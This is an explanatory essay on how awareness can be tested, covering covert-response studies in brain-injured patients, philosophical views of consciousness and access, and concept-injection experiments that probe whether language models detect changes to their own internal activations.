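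In *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, an editorial accompanying the study, Ropper repeated Nachev and Husain's objection to the simple imagery tasks but thought there were more persuasive reasons to accept that this one patient had truly communicated. He stressed that the result was rare and had appeared only in people injured by physical trauma, not in those whose brains had lacked oxygen or blood. He also warned that this kind of brain activity does not show that a patient has a continuous stream of thought, feels anxiety or despair, or understands his own predicament.

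Ropper is right that a correct answer about a father's name reveals little about the rest of a person's mental life. But his list of missing evidence includes memory, and the patient must have remembered both his father's name and the code. Ropper also thought doctors might eventually ask such patients about their medical care. Doctors could not check those answers, so they would have to rely on how well the patient had answered questions they could check.

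### Later tests

Most later research has looked for hidden responses to commands, which are easier to detect than answers. Jan Claassen and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 104 people who had not responded to commands after a recent brain injury. They told the patients to keep opening and closing one hand, then to stop opening and closing it. The two instructions use nearly the same words, so the comparison is close to the one Nachev and Husain had asked for. In 16 patients (15%), a computer program could identify from the recordings which instruction the patient had heard. A year later, 44% of these patients could look after themselves for at least eight hours at a time, compared with 14% of the others.

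The largest study of this kind is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* by Bodien, Schiff and colleagues (2024), which combined results from 353 adults at several centres. In each test, patients were asked to imagine or attempt an activity while a brain scanner or scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Some patients were tested with both methods. Of the 241 who had shown no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) passed at least one test. Of the 112 who could visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) did.

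Cognitive motor dissociation is the medical term for a response that appears in brain activity but not in visible behavior. The neuroscientist Marcello Massimini says in Scientific American's *How to Detect Consciousness in People, Animals and Maybe Even AI* (2025) that tennis-related brain activity is as good an indicator of consciousness as a squeeze of the hand. The comparison is apt, but a squeeze on command is weaker evidence than a correct answer to a neutral question. The study showed that the 60 patients responded to instructions, but it did not show that they could answer questions.

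Researchers have also tried to get answers from scalp recordings, which are cheaper than scans and work at the bedside. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) reports on 42 patients, of whom 14 had a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness, 17 were minimally conscious and 11 were locked in, meaning conscious but almost completely paralysed. The patients practised imagining two movements, such as lifting a weight with the right arm and moving the feet. In the first phase, the recordings of 31 patients differed enough between the two imagined movements for them to continue, and 28 reached the questions.

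In each block, the patients heard 48 yes/no questions in the voice of a familiar caregiver. Some were about their lives and others about numbers, logic or their surroundings. Each question had a "yes" version and a "no" version. For example, the experimenters asked "Is your name ...?" once with the right name and once with a wrong one. Patients replied by imagining one movement for "yes" and another for "no". The program's average accuracy was 76% to 78% for the unresponsive and minimally conscious patients, and above 80% for the locked-in patients.

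For each block, the researchers chose the program settings and the moment of the recording that gave the highest accuracy, which inflates these figures. The same analysis gave accuracies of 54% to 65.5% for the second before the patient was due to reply, when there should have been no answer to detect. The reply period was also several times longer than this earlier period, so it offered more chances of a high score by luck. The main comparisons left out blocks in which accuracy had not risen significantly above the earlier level, including more than half of the unresponsive patients' question blocks.

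The old objection that the brain activity may be automatic also applies to the 2026 experiment. Monti's team identified answers by comparing them with separate scans of imagined tennis and navigation, whereas the 2026 program was trained to separate "yes" from "no" using recordings from the question blocks themselves. It could therefore have picked up any difference between hearing one's own name and a stranger's, whether or not the patient imagined a movement. Questions about numbers and logic are less open to this explanation, but a brain might still react differently to true and false statements without any attempt to reply.

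*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* leaves open whether the patients can reliably answer a single question, and does not claim to have given them a reliable way to communicate. It suggests that averaging over many repetitions might permit slow communication. A stricter test would train the program on imagined movements alone, fix its settings in advance and then try it on new questions.

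### When no answer comes

A patient who fails the test may have been unconscious, but she may also have been asleep during that half-hour, deaf, unable to understand the language or too tired to go on. She may have heard the question but forgotten the code, or preferred not to take part. Tests that require a hand movement will miss people who are paralysed, and scans will miss those who cannot keep a scene in mind. Nicholas Schiff, a neurologist who worked on the 2024 study, told Scientific American that wandering attention and drowsiness are major problems even for healthy volunteers.

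Results from the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands help show how much a failed brain test should lower a doctor's estimate that a patient is aware. Suppose the tests detect 38% of aware patients and wrongly pass 5% of unaware ones. If the doctor initially puts the chance of awareness at 50%, a failed test should lower it only to about 40%, while a pass should raise it to 88%.

Under the same assumptions, about 60% of the unresponsive patients would have to be aware for 25% of them to have passed. This estimate is rough because patients with hidden awareness may find the tests easier or harder than patients who respond openly, and nobody knows the true rate of false passes.

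Repeating a test helps if the patient was merely drowsy, but a patient with aphasia needs a task that depends less on language. Some patients may also be conscious but cut off from the outside world, as in a dream, and so unable to perceive any question. Konkoly's lucid dreamers had agreed to answer, knew the code and had just signalled that they were aware of dreaming, yet the experimenters got no reply on 96 of 158 attempts.

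## Whether a judgement implies awareness

A patient who gives no answer may still be conscious, but Gurney thought that a correct answer shows that a person is conscious. Even if a hypnotised man passes every check so far, so that his replies clearly express judgements, Gurney still has to show that those judgements are conscious.

### Gurney's argument from analogy

Gurney argued that, in our experience, acts of this kind have always been accompanied by consciousness. A waking man who correctly says whether he heard a clap is conscious of what he reports, and the hypnotised man makes the same kind of report. Anyone who thinks consciousness is missing under hypnosis must therefore give a reason for treating hypnosis as an exception.

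Despine did make an exception. He held that even ideas in the hypnotic state have only a physical existence. On this view, the man's brain goes through the changes that normally accompany a thought, and these changes move his tongue, but he is not conscious of thinking anything. Correct answers cannot refute Despine, however many there are, because he can explain each one in the same way. But he could also explain any waking person's answers that way. To limit the claim to hypnosis, he needs a relevant difference between the hypnotised man and the same man when awake, and his subjects' loss of memory is weak evidence of one.

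Gurney's analogy is close because it compares a man with himself. Its weakness is the appeal to "all our experience". People do not experience their own unconscious judgements, so their own experience would show them no exceptions even if exceptions were common. Evidence of an exception has to come from people who act intelligently when there is separate reason to think they are unaware.

Epilepsy may provide such cases. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) mentions patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on mechanically, supposedly without any consciousness. People also sometimes obey commands during absence seizures, in which they briefly stop responding normally. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) points out that these people may not be fully unconscious, and that they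 seem to obey only commands for well-practised movements, such as walking or clenching a fist. Obeying such a command is more like Heidenhain's subject walking when he heard "go" than like answering a neutral question.

Blindsight is a better candidate, but researchers disagree about whether the patients' correct guesses are unconscious, and some of the guesses may not be judgements. Neither condition gives Despine a clear example of an unconscious person answering new questions about a changing fact. For hypnotised adults, then, Gurney was right to put the burden of proof on his opponents.

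### Access and experience

Ned Block, an American philosopher, thinks many arguments about consciousness go wrong because the word covers two things. One is phenomenal consciousness, which is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when a person hears a clap or feels a pain. Block says he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to examples.

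On Block's definition, a person is access-conscious of a clap if they can use the fact that it happened to reason and to guide their actions and speech rationally. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants chimpanzees to be able to qualify, though he thinks a report is often the best practical sign of access. Hill (2022) says in *Perceptual Consciousness* that Block has since broadened the definition to include information available for planning, forming memories of events and other higher mental abilities.

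Gurney's test is evidence of access, especially if the experimenter adds new questions and instructions. A man who can say whether the clap came before the cough, or infer that someone is standing behind the screen, is using the information in his reasoning. The test does not directly show whether hearing the clap was like anything for him.

Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight" to show that access could occur without experience. Real blindsight patients guess when someone offers them a few alternatives. The imaginary patient has learned to prompt himself, and he just knows that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, as some people just know what time it is. He can reason and talk about the line, but says he does not see it. Block doubts that anyone like this exists.

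A similar subject in Gurney's experiment would be a deaf man who somehow always knew when there had been a clap. He would answer "Was there a clap?" correctly every time but always say "no" to "Did you hear it?" Gurney's wording would distinguish him from someone who heard the claps. It would not distinguish the robot in Block's more extreme example, which performs the same computations as a person but has no experience, because the robot would also say that it had heard the clap. Block thinks such a robot is conceivable but acknowledges that this is very controversial.

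Experience might also occur without access. In another of Block's examples, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block thinks the person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. A yes/no question cannot test this, because asking "Do you hear a drill?" before noon would draw the person's attention to the noise.

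### Awareness as availability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is a separate kind of consciousness that Gurney's test could miss. His view builds on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised brain networks process information unconsciously in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it is available to many of them at once.

*Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for conscious access in vision. Neurons in the visual areas must represent the stimulus. Their activity must be strong and long-lasting enough to reach a network that includes parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. The activity must then "ignite", becoming self-sustaining and involving neurons throughout the brain.

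Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, argues that consciousness consists in this wide availability and is not a further effect of it. He compares consciousness to fame. A first-time novelist is about to appear on a magazine cover and a popular television show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month the world pays attention to nothing else. The novelist has everything that normally leads to fame, but he does not become famous, because fame consists in having the effects that famous people have. In the same way, if a clap affects what a man says, remembers and decides, Dennett sees no further question about whether he was conscious of it.

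Many people feel this leaves out the experience itself. Dennett compares them to Americans who think francs are worth only what they can be exchanged for, but dollars also have a value of their own. An economist can explain why people think this without believing in the extra value.

The best argument for this position is that nobody could test the alternative. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, imagine that surgeons cut the connections from a patient's colour areas to the higher areas of the brain. The colour areas still respond normally to a red apple. The patient recognises the apple, but insists that he sees no colour, and the red doesn't excite or calm him. A theory that separates experience from access could still claim that he is experiencing red. It is hard to see what could count against that claim if his denial and lack of reaction do not.

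Cohen and Dennett also consider connecting the isolated colour area to a loudspeaker. The speaker alone would not report colours, because it could not choose what to say or how to say it. A device that could make those choices probably would report them, but they think this would be because the colour information had become available to a wider system, not because the isolated area had already been conscious.

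If this position is right, a judgement is conscious when it draws on information that is widely available within the person, so Gurney's last step needs no separate proof of experience. A correct "yes" is still not enough by itself. Dennett would have no reason to call the meter conscious, because its reading affects only its display.

Block's position does not require the extreme case that Cohen and Dennett describe. Phillips (2026) points out in *In defense of a distinction* that experience without access is a much weaker idea than experience that could not influence behaviour in any way. For example, the noise of the drill might make someone speak louder before he realised he was hearing it.

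### Experience without report

*Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011) presents Block's argument that people are conscious of more than they can report or think about. The best-known evidence comes from George Sperling's experiments of 1960. He briefly showed people nine to twelve letters, and they could name only some of them. But when he signalled which group to name, just after the letters had vanished, they could name nearly all the letters in it. They did not know beforehand which group he would choose, so information about most of the letters must have lasted until the signal.

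Block thinks that people consciously see all the letters in detail, but that the details fade before people can report them all. Cohen and Dennett think people consciously identify only a few letters and have a general impression that there are others, which their brains store unconsciously until the signal directs attention to them. In a later version of the experiment, researchers replaced some of the letters with meaningless shapes, and people still said they had seen only letters. Readers also fail to notice when every word except the one they are looking at turns into a row of Xs.

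These results show that people overestimate how much detail they see, but not that people experience only what they can report, because someone may see a shape clearly without recognising that it isn't a letter. Sperling's participants would give the same answers whether they experienced the detail or stored it unconsciously, so his result fits both explanations equally well.

In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block suggests first finding the brain processes behind experience in clear cases, when people are confident about what they see and nobody has reason to doubt them. Researchers could then look for the same processes where a report is impossible. But the clear cases also involve the processes people use to report what they see. To decide which processes to look for, researchers would already need to know whether the reporting processes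 are part of the experience.

Block also has a different view of what consciousness is. In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness* (2001), he contrasts people who identify consciousness with a role, such as making information widely available, with those who identify it with the biological process that performs that role in the brain. If the second group is right, two systems could give the same answers although only one was conscious. A hypnotised man's answers would be good evidence of consciousness, because his brain presumably produces them much as it does when he is awake, but the same answers from a machine would be much weaker evidence.

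Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, try to combine the two approaches. They propose that information is conscious only if it is in a form that could feel like something and the rest of the system has access to it. On this proposal, even a very thorough version of Gurney's test would establish only one of these conditions.

Phillips objects that researchers cannot settle whether experience requires access by building access into the definition. If Block is right that the person in conversation was already experiencing the drill, the new definition only renames that experience. The objection is fair, but the proposal is still useful as a hypothesis about how the human brain works.

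### Awareness of one's own hearing

Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a second state that represents the first or, as Mudrik and colleagues put it, points at it. On these theories, a man's brain might register a clap and use the information without his being aware of the clap. To be aware of it, he must also represent himself as hearing it.

This idea is appealing mainly because it explains why a conscious experience seems to belong to someone. It also explains blindsight simply: the patient's brain represents the light but does not represent him as seeing it. Cohen and Dennett ask what an experience would be like if the person had no idea he was having it. Their question also favours a higher-order theory, because on such a theory there are no such experiences.

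Gurney's choice of words matters more on this view than on the other two, because "I heard a clap" is partly about the speaker. An informed "no" is especially good evidence, because the subject bases it on what he knows about his own hearing. The listener with earplugs who answers "I cannot tell" uses the same kind of knowledge.

But knowing how well one hears differs from representing what one is hearing now. The listener could know that her ears were working and still register a particular clap unconsciously. Her brain might also unconsciously estimate how well she can hear. An engineer could fit the sound-level meter with a small buzzer that tests the microphone before each trial, so that the meter displayed "cannot tell" when a cushion covered the microphone. Few people would think the buzzer had made the meter conscious. A supporter of a higher-order theory therefore has to say what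 kind of self-representation awareness requires, and cannot treat every informed "no" as proof of awareness.

### How to validate a test

Doctors can check a new test for a disease against an existing reliable one. Bayne and colleagues explain that this is much harder for consciousness, because a new test would be unnecessary if there were an independent way to tell which patients, animals or machines were conscious. They are concerned with phenomenal consciousness, so they treat abilities such as following commands only as possible signs of it.

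The most important property for Gurney's argument is what Bayne and colleagues call specificity. Unconscious subjects rarely pass a highly specific test. But a test may be highly specific in one population and not in another. Following commands, for example, is good evidence of consciousness in brain-injured patients but may show little about whether an AI system is conscious. Specificity doesn't measure how often conscious patients fail, so researchers have to estimate that separately.

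One of the three ways Bayne and colleagues discuss to support a test of consciousness is to argue that it is a variant of a test people already accept. For example, if a patient who squeezes a hand on command counts as conscious, so should one who imagines tennis on command. Gurney made the same kind of argument when he extended the ordinary trust in waking people's answers to the answers of hypnotised people. Such an argument works only for populations in which the original test is reliable, and it does not explain why the original test is evidence of consciousness.

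Another way is to rely on a theory of consciousness, but researchers take at least 22 theories seriously. The theories can disagree even about familiar animals. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* (2024) gives the example of pain in fish. If consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, fish cannot feel pain because they have no cortex. If feedback within sensory areas is enough, they may be able to. Relying on a theory also risks circularity, because researchers need tests of consciousness to find out which theory is right.

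Bayne and colleagues prefer a third strategy, which resembles the development of the thermometer. People first relied on their sense that boiling water is hotter than ice. They built instruments that agreed with such obvious judgements, and later trusted the instruments enough to correct their own impressions. A thermometer can show that a tiled floor is the same temperature as a rug, even though the floor feels colder. The comparison assumes that consciousness, like heat, has a single underlying nature that researchers can discover.

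The strategy has several steps:

1. Researchers try a number of tests on healthy adults, whose reports they have good reason to trust.
2. They take the tests that agree with one another and try them on a similar population, such as sleeping or sedated adults.
3. If one test disagrees with the rest, they consider whether it is unsuitable for that population or less reliable than they thought. This may also change how much they trust it in healthy adults.
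4. They use the revised tests on a slightly less familiar population, and repeat the process.

It is important to use different kinds of test because they are less likely to share the same faults. A researcher who asked ten versions of Gurney's question might mistake a trained link for awareness every time. Measuring the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse would avoid that mistake, although it might lead to others.

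It is not obvious which populations are similar. Bayne and colleagues note that a newborn baby is closer to a healthy adult human than an octopus is by some measures, but an adult octopus may be closer by others. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) suggests comparing what systems are made of, how their parts affect one another and how their activity changes over time. These comparisons would make it easier to examine the assumptions behind each extension, but researchers would still need a theory to decide which similarities matter.

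### A hypnotised adult, a crow and a meter

Suppose a hypnotised adult, a trained crow and a sound-level meter each indicate correctly, on every one of 200 trials, whether there was a clap. How strongly this counts as evidence of awareness in each case depends on how likely the same success would be without awareness. The figures below are invented to show the reasoning.

| | Chance of success if aware | Chance of success if unaware | Effect on the odds of awareness |
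|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised adult | 90% | 5% | Multiplied by 18 |
| Crow | 90% | 45% | Doubled |
| Sound-level meter | 100% | 100% | No change |

Someone who began with even odds of awareness for both the adult and the crow should now put the chance at about 95% for the adult and 67% for the crow. The result should not change anyone's estimate for the meter, because an engineer built it to give those answers whether or not meters can be aware. Researchers cannot measure the figures in the middle column directly, so they have to justify each one separately.

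For the adult, the experimenter can compare the same man awake and hypnotised. If he answers new questions equally well in both states, and his brain responds to a magnetic pulse with similar complexity, there is little reason to suppose that he needs awareness for the task only when he is awake. Block's distinction poses little difficulty for this comparison, because the same brain is doing the same kind of work.

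The crow is harder to judge. Long training could have produced correct answers without awareness, which is why the table gives an unaware crow a fairly high chance of success. Nieder's team revealed the response rule only after the stimulus, which makes it less likely that the crow had simply learned to link the stimulus to a response. Researchers could add a test of what Bayne and colleagues call unlimited associative learning, in which an animal learns about new combinations of stimuli across a delay and can reverse what it has learned. Success on both tests would be better evidence of awareness than success on either one.

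The three positions could lead to different conclusions about the crow. A workspace theorist would ask how many of the crow's abilities can use the information about the clap. Block could accept that the crow has access, but ask whether its brain has the biological process that produces experience in people. A higher-order theorist would look for evidence that the crow represents its own hearing, for example by choosing a third response when noise would have hidden the clap. *All animals are conscious in their own way* (2024) considers starting instead from the hypothesis that all animals are conscious. The burden of proof would then fall on anyone who denied that the crow was conscious, but whether it was conscious of the clap would remain an open question.

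All three positions give reasons to doubt that the meter is aware. Its reading is available only to the display, it has none of the biology known to accompany experience, and it does not represent itself as hearing. Engineers' understanding of how it works is not a good reason to doubt that it is aware, because neuroscientists may one day understand a person's brain just as well.

A machine that could discuss the clap and answer unscripted questions would be a harder case. Its answers could be evidence of access, but *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) points out that different theories can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether an AI system is conscious. Even if the test worked in humans, that would not validate it for such a machine, particularly if the machine had learned from human writing how people describe what they hear.

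## Language models asked to detect changes inside themselves

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people describing what they see, hear and feel. Its developers then train it further to answer questions. A model may say it is aware only because people usually do, just as almost anyone says "yes" to "Can you hear me?" A "no" is also weak evidence, since the later training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts.

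A model can describe itself correctly without looking inward. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned those words in training. A better test uses a fact that changes from trial to trial and that the model cannot have read about. Lindsey created such a fact by altering the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models, and asked them whether they noticed.

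### How concept injection works

A model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in dozens of successive layers. Lindsey's experiment changes these numbers in the following way:

1. The experimenter asks the model "Tell me about bread" and records its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
2. The experimenter does the same with many other words and subtracts their average. What remains is a pattern linked to bread.
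3. In a new conversation, a prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on some trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, the experimenter adds the bread pattern to the activations from just before the question until the end of the reply. On the other trials, nothing is added.
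5. A second model grades the replies.

This is a yes/no detection task, and the trials without an injection are catch trials. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model cannot find the answer in the text.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

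Some failures resemble the answers of Janet's patients. After the pattern for "ocean" was injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The pattern plainly affected the reply, but injecting a pattern makes a model more likely to write about the matching concept whatever question it is asked.

Lindsey did not rely on asking models what they were thinking about, since a model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because the injected activity makes that word more likely. But a pattern linked to love has no obvious link to the word "yes". Lindsey infers that a model that answers "yes" after an injection and "no" otherwise must in some way have registered that its own state was unusual.

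This closely resembles Gurney's argument but has an extra difficulty. A clap reaches a person through the ears, whereas an injection acts directly on the system that produces the answer. It might make that system more likely to answer "yes", much as an electrode makes a leg muscle contract. Catch trials cannot reveal this effect because they contain no injection.

The results have three possible explanations, which call for different controls:

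| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection pushes the model towards "yes" | Ask unrelated questions under injection | More "yes" answers to those questions too |
| The model detects that something is abnormal | Make the prompt strange without injecting anything | "Yes" to strange prompts as well as injections |
| The model detects the particular concept | Inject the concept and ask for any word | The right name more often when the question is about injected thoughts |

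### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that Claude normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. This rules out a general bias toward "yes" strong enough to overturn those answers, but a weaker bias could still explain the main result if a "no" to the question about injected thoughts is easier to overturn. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of answering "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, and a 0.03% chance when asked whether people can breathe underwater. An injection that multiplies the odds of "yes" by about seven would raise the first figure to 50% and the second only to about 0.2%.

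Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, avoided this problem by measuring the change in log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, whether it had detected an injected thought, and also asked it questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection shifted both kinds of answer by almost the same amount (correlation 0.999, average difference −0.006). They conclude that yes/no detection does not work as a test of small models, because the "yes" answers reflect only a general push toward "yes".

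Their appendix draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It reports a correlation of 0.999 between answers to the detection question and answers to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", and takes this as confirmation that the model was sensitive to the injection and not just leaning towards "yes". The correlation does not fit that claim, because it means that the two sets of answers moved together, as they would if the injection made "yes" more likely in general. If the injection had affected only the detection question, the answers about 1+1 would have stayed flat.

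Even a perfect correlation would not prove that the push was equally strong for both questions, because one shift could always be ten times the other. The average difference shows that they were equal. However, the appendix gives −0.006 as the average of the control signal itself and describes 12 settings instead of 40, so the main text, the appendix or both must contain a mistake. The main text's conclusion makes more sense, but the figures need checking.

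A uniform push toward "yes" does not explain the results in some larger models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then asked the model about the injection and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". With a plain prompt, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

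Injection changed the rate of "yes" answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. For confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the rate changed by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the prompts it changed more than the rate for the question about injection. Injection therefore seems to unsettle answers that the model was not sure of. But for the question about injection, a rise from 0.8% to 39.9% means the odds of "yes" grew about 80 times. The same increase in odds would take an evenly balanced question, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, from 50% to about 99%, whereas the rate for questions of that kind changed by at most 8 points.

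The prompt told the model that a concept had been injected, even on trials without an injection. That statement cannot explain why the model's answers differed between the two kinds of trial, but it may have made the model more likely to say "yes" when something was unusual.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used control questions much closer to the real one. They tested two of the largest freely available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials, but with only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%.

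They then kept the form of the prompt but changed the question. In one version, the model had to say whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always said "no" without an injection, but with an injection at one setting it said "yes" 16% of the time. When asked whether it could feel its hands, it said "yes" 29% of the time at the same setting. Both rates were lower than its rate of "yes" answers about injected thoughts at that layer, so a push towards "yes" seems to explain some of those answers but not all of them.

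At many other layers, an injected model was about as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald do not count its answers at those layers as introspection. An earlier version of their paper treated the layers where the two rates differed as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this evidence when they found that the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself also lowered how often it reported a thought.

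Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give another argument against the idea that an injected pattern simply pushes a model towards "yes", in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. If adding a pattern did this along a single direction, subtracting it should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma-3-27B detected easily and injected the difference between the two patterns, once in each direction. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injected thought both times.

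### Detecting that something is abnormal

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma produces its answer. Some parts of the network promote "no" unless other parts suppress them. An injected pattern activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to certain kinds of change. Together, these features suppress the parts that promote "no". When the researchers reset those parts to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

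Gemma's "no" thus seems to be a default rather than an informed answer. The mechanism also depends on the later training. Before that training, Gemma said "yes" on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without one.

A model that reports an injected thought might be responding to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or inside itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials with no injection but with a strange instruction telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials. Even when the prompt offered a separate answer for manipulated text, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

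The models' "yes" therefore does not mean that someone has altered their activations, though it may still depend on something unusual inside them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that detecting an abnormality can itself be introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Similarly, a man may notice ringing without knowing whether it comes from a bell or from his own ears. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from.

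Their deeper objection is that a simple rule could give the same answers. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations passed a certain size would reliably detect strong injections, just as the sound-level meter detects claps. The models are not following a rule that simple, because random patterns of the same size are much less effective at triggering a report than patterns linked to concepts. But they could be following a more complicated rule that is just as fixed as the meter's.

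### Asking where the change was

Experimenters can avoid a bias towards "yes" by asking the model where they made a change instead of whether they made one. Hahami and colleagues showed models a numbered list of sentences, injected a pattern into the activations for one of them, and asked for its number. With ten sentences, Llama-3.2-1B was right 9.6% of the time, averaged over layers and injection strengths, which is no better than guessing. After training on examples of its own altered activations, it averaged 60.6%.

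They also report that the training carried over to a task the model had not practised, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30% to 52%. Guessing would give 50%, so the average is weak evidence of a new ability, but accuracy at the best setting rose from 50% to 100%.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on self-reports can produce answers that bypass the signal the model is supposed to report. This is another reason to be careful with trained reports. The problem was smaller when they altered the signal artificially and trained the model to report the new value. Hahami's team also trained on artificial changes, so this concern applies less to their method.

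Zou and colleagues tested detection and location together. They injected a concept at one of ten positions or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, Gemma-3-12B found the right position on 66% of injection trials and correctly answered "none" on 88% of trials without an injection. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 44% and 63%. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama's false-alarm rate was 87%. The experiment used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and accuracy would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

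Finding the altered sentence may require very little of a model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using the model's activations just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Classifier | Model's own answer |
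|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37% | – |
| Early in training | 98% | 11% |
| Released base model | 99% | 90% |

An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, even in a network with random weights. A model could learn to report that trace without any general ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues do not show that the model uses the same trace as their classifier, and they say their results do not rule out introspection.

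### Detecting the particular concept

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured how often models that accept both images and text name an injected concept when they aren't asked about injected thoughts. They showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey picture, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked for the first word that came to mind. The model gave the exact word for the concept 3% of the time. When they asked about injected thoughts instead, it both reported a thought and gave the exact word 31% of the time.

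Gemma answered "yes" on 45% of these injection trials and gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. These rates give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about 1.4, a strong bias towards "no". Random patterns of the same strength never produced a "yes", and injection did not change any of Gemma's correct "no" answers to 100 factual questions.

None of the five other models showed the same ability to name the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B often detected a change but usually could not name it. It reported a thought on 61% of injection trials and 9% of trials with a random pattern, but gave the exact word only 3% of the time, less than when it was asked for any word (9%).

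Lederman and Mahowald believe that models generally detect that something is wrong and then guess what it is. Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those times it said "apple". Wrong names also tended to come early in a reply, after about 12 words, while right ones could take more than 40. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the right concept much less often, so the right names seem to have come largely from the injection continuing during the reply.

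They also point out that the wrong names were unrelated to the injected concepts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their grading instructions counted any related concept as correct. If the model had said "flour" after an injection of bread, the grader would probably have marked it correct, so the remaining errors would be mostly unrelated words. Even with this generous grading, Qwen named the concept correctly on at most 14% of coherent trials at any layer, so it clearly detected far more injections than it could name.

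Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that some information about the concept survives after the injection ends. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used its activations near the final layer to see which number it favoured. With the prompt that worked best, this method almost always identified "programming" and never identified "bread" or "cats". The injected pattern could not have produced these results simply by making the model write the concept's name, because the answer was a number that changed with the order of the list. The researchers accept that the information may persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

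### Objects and sounds that are not there

Gurney asked the subject about an external stimulus, and an experimenter can do the same with a model. An audio-language model accepts recordings as well as text, so the experimenter could play it the same street noise with and without a clap and ask each time, "Is there a clap in this recording?"

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran an equivalent test with 108 photographs. Gemma said "yes" 96% of the time when asked about an object that was present and 7% of the time when asked about one that was absent. The researchers then injected a pattern for the absent object into the part of the network processing the photograph. "Yes" answers rose only to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random patterns had a similar effect. But when the researchers asked for a caption instead, 87% of the captions mentioned the absent object. If audio models behave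 the same way, a yes-or-no question could miss sounds that the models would wrongly include in a description.

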